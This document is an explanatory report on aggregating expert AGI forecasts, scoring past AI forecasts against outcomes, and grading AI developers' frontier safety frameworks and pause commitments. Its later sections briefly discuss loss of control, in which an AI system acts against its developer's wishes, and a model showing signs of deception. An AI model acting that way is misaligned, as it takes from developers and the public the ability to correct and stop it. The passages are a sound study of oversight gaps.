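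The mean is a poor way to summarise forecast dates. In 2023 the median respondent gave full automation of labour a 50% chance within 70 years. The mean, as reported by Adamczewski, was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers. Even in Müller and Bostrom's much earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which capped answers at the year 5000, the median 50% date was 2040 and the mean was 2081. For this reason, organisers tend to average the probabilities for each year instead of the years themselves.

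A median can hide a divided group. Suppose 11 experts state the probability of AGI by 2035. Six say 5% and five say 90%, so the median is 5%. If one of the six switches to 90%, the median jumps to 90%, even though the other ten have not changed their answers. The mean only rises from 44% to 51%, but no expert gave a probability close to either figure. A planner should know that there are two camps and find out what divides them.

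A median forecast or opinion can hide how much experts disagree. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace than the present one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current pace. The median answer was therefore the current pace, although the fewest respondents chose it. In LEAP's first results, the top quartile of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while the bottom quartile gave 30%. Adamczewski found two clusters in the 2023 forecasts for automating all occupations by 2080 or 2100, one near zero and the other near certainty.

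Another method averages odds instead of probabilities (a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9). The organiser multiplies the odds of all n forecasters and takes the nth root, which is their geometric mean:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

In Adamczewski's example, two people give probabilities of 1% and 10%. The ordinary mean is 5.5% and the odds method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean hardly changes, at 5.05%, while the odds method falls to 1.0%. The odds method is more sensitive to the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand, which is right if the person has good reasons for her answer and wrong if she is merely overconfident. A single answer of exactly zero also makes the result zero, so Adamczewski could not use the method on the AI Impacts data without first replacing extreme answers with milder ones of his own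 choosing.

Some organisers also push the combined forecast away from 50% by raising the combined odds to a power greater than 1, which researchers call extremising. They reason that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is suitably cautious, so an average of their forecasts is too cautious given the group's combined evidence.

Suppose three people start at 50% and each finds an independent clue that justifies moving to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Any average of their answers is 70%, but someone who knew all three clues would multiply the odds to get (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93%. Extremising the average by raising its odds to the power of 3 gives the same result. If all three had found the same clue, the right answer would still be 70%, and extremising would make the forecast overconfident.

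Extremising can even push a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose the three people start from a base rate of 10% and independent clues move each of them to 30%. Every clue makes the event more likely, and combining them properly gives about 86%. Pushing 30% away from 50% with the same power gives 7%. The right point to push away from is therefore the base rate, but nobody agrees what that is for AGI. Tournament organisers can choose the power by checking which one worked best on past questions, but Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed for this.

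### When many experts count as few

Averaging works because individual errors partly cancel out. Errors that everyone shares do not. If all experts are equally accurate and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, then n experts are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

experts whose errors are independent.

| Experts asked | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
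| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between forecasters' errors, asking 1,580 people is hardly better than asking ten. The real correlation for AI forecasts is unknown but unlikely to be small, because AI researchers use the same models, read the same papers and see the same charts of time horizons. If those charts exaggerate progress in ordinary work, as Naam argues, most of their readers will overestimate it.

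A large sample gives AI Impacts a fairly precise estimate of what the kinds of researchers who respond believe, and lets it compare groups and question wordings. But a precise estimate of their opinion can still be far from the actual date. Adding people who are likely to make different mistakes, such as specialists in electricity supply or in how firms adopt technology, would improve the forecast more than adding another thousand authors from the same conferences.

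The same caution applies to agreement between methods. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they treat this as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The methods are only partly independent, because traders read the surveys, survey respondents read the models, and everyone involved saw the same AI systems improve after 2022. The agreement is therefore good evidence that informed opinion has moved, but somewhat weaker evidence that AGI is closer than people used to think.

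## Whose forecasts of AI progress have come true?

Enough forecasts about AI have now reached their target dates to compare how accurate the main groups have been. Most groups underestimated how fast test scores and revenue would rise, and superforecasters underestimated test scores more than AI specialists did. Company leaders tended to overestimate the pace of progress. The record goes back only to 2021, and it is weak evidence about who is right on AGI.

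### Two early contests

In August 2021 machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group started a forecasting contest with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Professional forecasters on Hypermind predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. The best score by that date was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

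The miss looked worse because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. But the forecasters also expected 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the best model scored about 68%, which they had thought very unlikely. Their forecasts were somewhat too low on a video-recognition test and somewhat too high on one that uses images altered to fool the model, so they had not underestimated progress on every test.

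Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions. This may explain part of the error, but it can't explain all of it. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score, and they worked without that limit. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast.

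A year of feedback seems to have helped Steinhardt's own forecasting, though two good forecasts are a short record. In July 2022 he forecast the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, both results fell well within his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The participants were 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

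| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models probably explains all four results, so the evidence is closer to what a single question would provide, or about 3 to 1. This supports giving AI specialists more weight on next year's test scores, but it hardly justifies ignoring superforecasters.

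Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In these comparisons, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI. They may have done better on AI because they knew the technology, or because they were optimistic in general and AI happened to advance quickly.

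Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Educated members of the public did far worse, with accuracy equivalent to the 3rd percentile of participants.

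### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, AI Digest invited people to forecast AI's progress during 2025. The leaderboard had 413 entrants according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), while Epoch AI counts 421. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. They were far from typical, as half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

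| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
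| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They underestimated annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) by nearly half and expected more than three times as much public concern as there was.

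The benchmark forecasts were a little easier than the starting values suggest, because two thirds of the entrants on the leaderboard made theirs after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The announcement came while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. Predicting a FrontierMath score of 40% is much easier when the best score so far is known to be 24% than when it is 2%.

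Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave forecasters a starting value that was too low. That value used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher, came third overall but forecast revenue of only about $17 billion. She writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she probably multiplied the starting value by a growth rate she thought plausible. The same growth rate applied to $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, so the wrong baseline may account for about half of her error. Revenue still grew faster than she expected, though she had been too optimistic on most benchmarks.

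Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The median forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework during the year, so forecasts for that category can't be scored.

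People who expected HLMI by 2030 generally forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, who mostly expect fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st. Those are good results, but the three had chosen to publish their names with their forecasts, so they may not represent all the staff who took part.

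### LEAP forecasts and Todd's scorecard

Some of the LEAP panel's forecasts can now be checked too. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared some of them with events in October 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the following figures.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 (most panelists lower) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
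| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 (average lower) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

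Independent sources support some of these outcomes. Epoch AI's figure of 40.7% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 matches Todd's. The later 94% is less comparable with the forecasts, because Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in June 2026. On revenue, Reuters reported in August that Anthropic had passed $65 billion, citing one unnamed source, and The Business Times put OpenAI above $40 billion. Together these total about $105 billion, close to Todd's figure. Todd is the only source for the other rows, and his own forecasts were among those he scored.

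He is critical of his own forecasts. Three of the five fell within his stated ranges, but the FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro results were far above them. If he meant each range to have an 80% chance of containing the result, a well-calibrated forecaster would still miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time. The fact that he underestimated progress both times is more informative than the number of misses.

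Scoring the forecasts in October also favours Todd's conclusion that almost everyone was too cautious, because an underestimate of a rising quantity can be proved wrong before the deadline, while an overestimate can't. A forecast of three hours by December failed in April, but a forecast of 20 hours would still have been open when Todd wrote. His own median for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out to be an overestimate. This bias doesn't explain the two benchmark errors, though, because both scores passed his forecasts a full year before the deadline.

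Todd traces his errors to two habits. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster one continued. He also read benchmark scores too literally. When a score is low and growing by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecast of another two points will be far too low.

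### A famous mathematics problem

The largest error on record is in a forecast about mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

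On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean version does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution and that the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The proof has not yet been fully validated, which Todd expects could take several years.

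On 10 November, five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to review its work accepted a proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the physicists checked the Lean code against the problem but do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not released.

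Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs, which accepted every step. Someone outside the team still has to confirm that the statement at the top of the code correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, is 98 or 99% sure the proof is correct. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that day, but nobody outside their team had checked it by late November.

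People could still disagree about whose forecasts these results support. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis and steered Claude towards a version of the problem he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. Someone who had forecast that AI would not solve such a problem alone could fairly ask whether this counts. A forecasting question that required the Clay prize to be awarded would stay open even longer.

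If the proofs hold, the milestone came decades before the median forecast of 2054, though that forecast left some chance of an earlier date. A constant yearly chance that reaches 50% after 30 years is about 2.3% a year, which gives roughly a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd had put the probability at 7% by December 2027. If he made that estimate when he joined the panel in August 2025, the constant rate gives about 5% for the same period, so his forecast hardly differed from the median researcher's, even though he expected fast progress. He says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

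### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* makes many dated numerical predictions, and its authors have graded them by pace. If the scenario has AI reach some level 12 months after publication and it takes 16 months, progress has gone at 75% of the scenario's pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put the overall figure for 2025 at about 65%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the figure had risen to between 70% and 90% in August 2026.

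Not all of the rise can be attributed to faster progress, because Lifland and his co-authors also changed their grading. For the August grade, they dropped older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and changed how they graded AI's effect on research. The grade also depends on the method of averaging. They had reached 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, but a plain average of the individual predictions would have given 75% for the same year.

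The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. The authors consider its early-2026 section, on the automation of coding, very accurate. They consider the mid-2026 section less accurate, since China does not appear to have merged its AI projects into one national effort. Their biggest error was in forecasting public concern about AI, at least on the survey measure they had chosen.

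Grading a scenario is also different from grading its authors' probabilities. *AI 2027* described roughly the most likely course of events, but its authors' median dates were later than those in the scenario. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, although the model he was using at the time gave December 2028. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

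Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have changed their forecasts a good deal. In early 2026, Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. METR's November report on Anthropic then led Lifland and colleagues to move their date to 2027 and to judge that AI's effect on research was ahead of what the scenario had predicted.

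This is hard to reconcile with the August grading, in which AI's effect on research was one of the areas furthest behind the scenario. Three months of progress can hardly explain the change, so the new evidence must have changed their estimate of where AI already stood. That evidence is largely METR's judgement about one company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were making revisions they should have made months earlier.

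*AI 2027* looks much less accurate when compared with data on AI's performance at real work. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario had projected. Its apparent accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether it is judged by revenue, test scores or reliable work.

### Company leaders and the economy

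Company leaders have a mixed record, and some of their forecasts plainly failed. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists his date for AGI as the end of 2026. It also lists Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, as giving about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, which no event in 2026 could refute.

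Other predictions are harder to judge. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, a much narrower claim. Graders could call the original forecast right, late or wrong, depending on whose code they count.

Todd's rule of thumb is that developments leaders expect within six months take six to 18 months. If the rule holds, leaders' forecasts are useful for their direction but up to a year too early. Testing it properly would require a list of every dated prediction the leaders made, including the forgotten ones. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". People retell that exchange because Schmidt turned out to be right, so without Schmidt's other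 predictions and Marcus's other objections it is poor evidence of how well either man forecasts.

A publication that grades all its own predictions every year avoids much of this problem. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* says its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It marked this as a miss a year later, though spending has since passed that level. Marking it as a miss was still right, because a company that had signed a one-year contract based on the prediction would have lost money.

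Forecasts of small economic effects have held up better. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that none has appeared. Any forecasts of mass unemployment by 2026 were therefore wrong. In a March 2025 article, he predicted that most of the economy would carry on much as normal "for a while".

However, forecasting little change is easy when change is rare. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance each year that AI will transform employment. She gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0009 for every year in which it doesn't, but so could a forecaster who has never thought about AI. Some people also correctly expected small economic effects, but because they wrongly thought the models would stay weak. People who expected both rapid progress on tests and small economic effects have a more impressive record, since either prediction could have been wrong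 on its own.

### From next year's scores to AGI dates

So far, there is little sign that people who forecast benchmarks well can also be trusted on AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-term risks. The 2025 survey found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) early and those who expected it late.

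The AI Futures Project points out that the survey's forecasters were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on course for HLMI in 2030. The inference is naive because forecasters with later dates were just as accurate, and the same reasoning would support their dates too.

Epoch AI explains how two people can agree about what AI will do next year but expect AGI decades apart. One may think benchmark scores are a good guide to progress towards HLMI, while the other thinks they leave out most of what matters. Its example is Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland expected AGI in around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away, and much of their disagreement is about what the benchmarks mean.

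Suppose two forecasters who disagree about AGI had both forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. The result of 40.7% would make both look skilful but wouldn't help show who is right about AGI. They would learn more from a question on which their views of AGI lead to different forecasts, such as whether AI will complete a three-month project in an ordinary company without help by 2028. If one gives this a 60% chance and the other 15%, a success would favour the first forecaster's view by 4 to 1, and a failure would favour the second's by about 2 to 1.

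Few forecasts of AI progress have reached the date when they can be checked, and people may still disagree even when the evidence is good. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

The one question in the 2022 tournament that bears directly on AGI is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome much more likely.

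## How prepared are AI developers, judged by their published policies?

Much of the public evidence on how prepared developers are for more capable AI comes from their frontier safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. Two non-profits have organised detailed gradings of developers, and the marks were low. The top marks were 34% for a developer's framework in one and a C+ for safety practices in the other. The grades are better evidence of gaps in what companies have promised than of how companies behave.

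### What a framework contains

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve that had done so and six that had not. Developers can now use their frameworks to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

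A complete framework has six connected parts. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part | What the developer has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which harms its models could cause, and how | A small group makes a biological weapon with a model's help |
| Capability threshold | Which ability makes the harm plausible | The model raises such a group's chance of success by one percentage point |
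| Evaluation | Which test would reveal that ability | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model |
| Safeguard | Which protection it needs, and how strong | Filters that stop 99.5% of attempts |
| Decision right | Who decides, and who can overrule them | A risk officer can block a release, and only the board can reverse her |
| Pause rule | What stops if the safeguard falls short | No release and no larger model until the filters pass |

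The 99.5% comes from a limit on acceptable risk. Suppose the developer will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model enables such an attack. It expects 20 groups a year to try, and it expects an unprotected model to add about 0.2 attacks a year. Filters have to stop 99.5% of attempts to reduce that to 0.001, which meets the limit. If testers find that 2% get through, the risk is about 0.4%, four times the limit, and the pause rule applies. The assumptions could be badly wrong, especially the number of groups, but outsiders could dispute each of them and would notice if the developer later raised its limit to 0.5%.

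If any part is missing, the others are much less useful. A developer won't test for a risk it hasn't thought of, and a worrying test result changes little if nobody has the authority to act on it.

### From a test result to an action

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

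The tests for this threshold have been inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because knowing biology is different from producing a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

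Anthropic chose to act as though its models had crossed the threshold, and in May 2025 it switched on protections that it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, maintain access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, reward people who report weaknesses, and secure the model against theft. Under the policy, every developer should also be able to make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but does not guarantee it.

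Anthropic's policy links test results to safeguards, and to its credit, the company followed it when the evidence was unclear. The policy's weak points are the words "significantly" and "strong", for which it gives no numbers. There is also a gap between Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry at the next threshold, which concerns expert teams developing new weapons. Anthropic recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a RAND Corporation scale, but it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use.

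OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in more detail who decides. According to Stelling and colleagues, staff send a report on a model's capabilities to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges how dangerous the model is and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework has two levels of danger, High and Critical, and OpenAI commits to halting further development at Critical.

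This procedure became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. The framework described in detail the security a High model needs but had no equivalent for a Critical one, so readers could expect a halt without knowing what would allow OpenAI to resume. AI Lab Watch had raised a similar objection to the 2025 version in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It considered that version better than the old one but underspecified, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI must be that they work.

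### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from an earlier proposal, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, had led that proposal. Scores on each criterion run from 0%, if the framework never mentions the matter, to 100%, if it could hardly do better. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). The overall score gives equal weight to four areas.

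| Developer | Governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
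| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The last row shows that a developer would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing provision on each criterion. The gap is widest in governance. Banking and nuclear power have long used boards, auditors and risk officers, so developers could adopt those arrangements now, yet eight of the twelve score zero for having an executive responsible for risk. In risk analysis, even the best provisions reach only 39%, which suggests that part of the problem is that the science is undeveloped. Stelling and colleagues are cautious about copying because sixteen of the 65 highest scores come from outside the five leading developers, and a company with weaker models may find it easy to promise measures it will not need for years.

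Stelling and colleagues consider risk analysis the weakest area, although the median for risk identification is a point lower. Risk analysis covers the kind of calculation that produced the 99.5% in the example above. None of the twelve frameworks states an acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm would be too high. Nor does any framework give a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them. Outsiders therefore can't check a developer's claim that its safeguards are sufficient.

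The median score was only 6% for protection against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it. Frameworks mostly describe research that the developers hope to do. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

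Anthropic's score of 34% measures what its framework promises, not how safe the company is. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework makes certain promises without judging whether the promised measures would work, so a developer could score well for a threshold set far too high. They describe their criteria as an ideal that goes beyond current practice, and say low scores may be natural in such a young field. They acknowledge that reasonable people could score some passages differently, and they publish their reasons for all 780 scores. The score applies to Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

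### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Its staff used public documents, test results, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The experts chose how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators within its domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

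| Company | Average (A = 4.0) | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

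These grades come from the index's scorecard. The report's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but a C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI's average is just below that. Even if all seven experts had graded all six domains, raising about three of those 42 grades by one step would have lifted OpenAI to a C+. Its fall from a C+ in the previous edition is therefore weak evidence that its safety practices got worse. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much too large to be explained by a few one-step differences in grading.

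Existential safety was the weakest domain. It covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, monitoring of models inside the company, and safety research. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which scored higher than the others for their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is inadequate as the main strategy because "detection is not prevention". A developer that finds signs of deception in a model still needs a way to stop the model from causing harm.

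That criticism is fair, but nobody has yet shown how to control AI far more capable than people, so a D+ in this domain reflects an unsolved scientific problem as well as a lack of effort. This makes the grade more useful for judging whether a company is ready than for judging which company is trying hardest.

The index found that no company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing was completed only after its own staff had used the model broadly for a period. That leaves a gap in protection if models become dangerous before release, for example by helping to train their successors.

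### The retreat from promises to pause

A pause rule is the most demanding part of a framework because a developer that pauses can lose its lead. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic said its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, likewise describe the old policy as a set of capability levels with required protections and a commitment to pause.

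In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In place of the pause, the company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, and outside experts must review the risk reports in some circumstances. It says the goals are not "hard commitments" and that it will openly grade its own progress towards them.

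Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models alone. RAND considers protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

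The company argues mainly that pausing alone could make everyone less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

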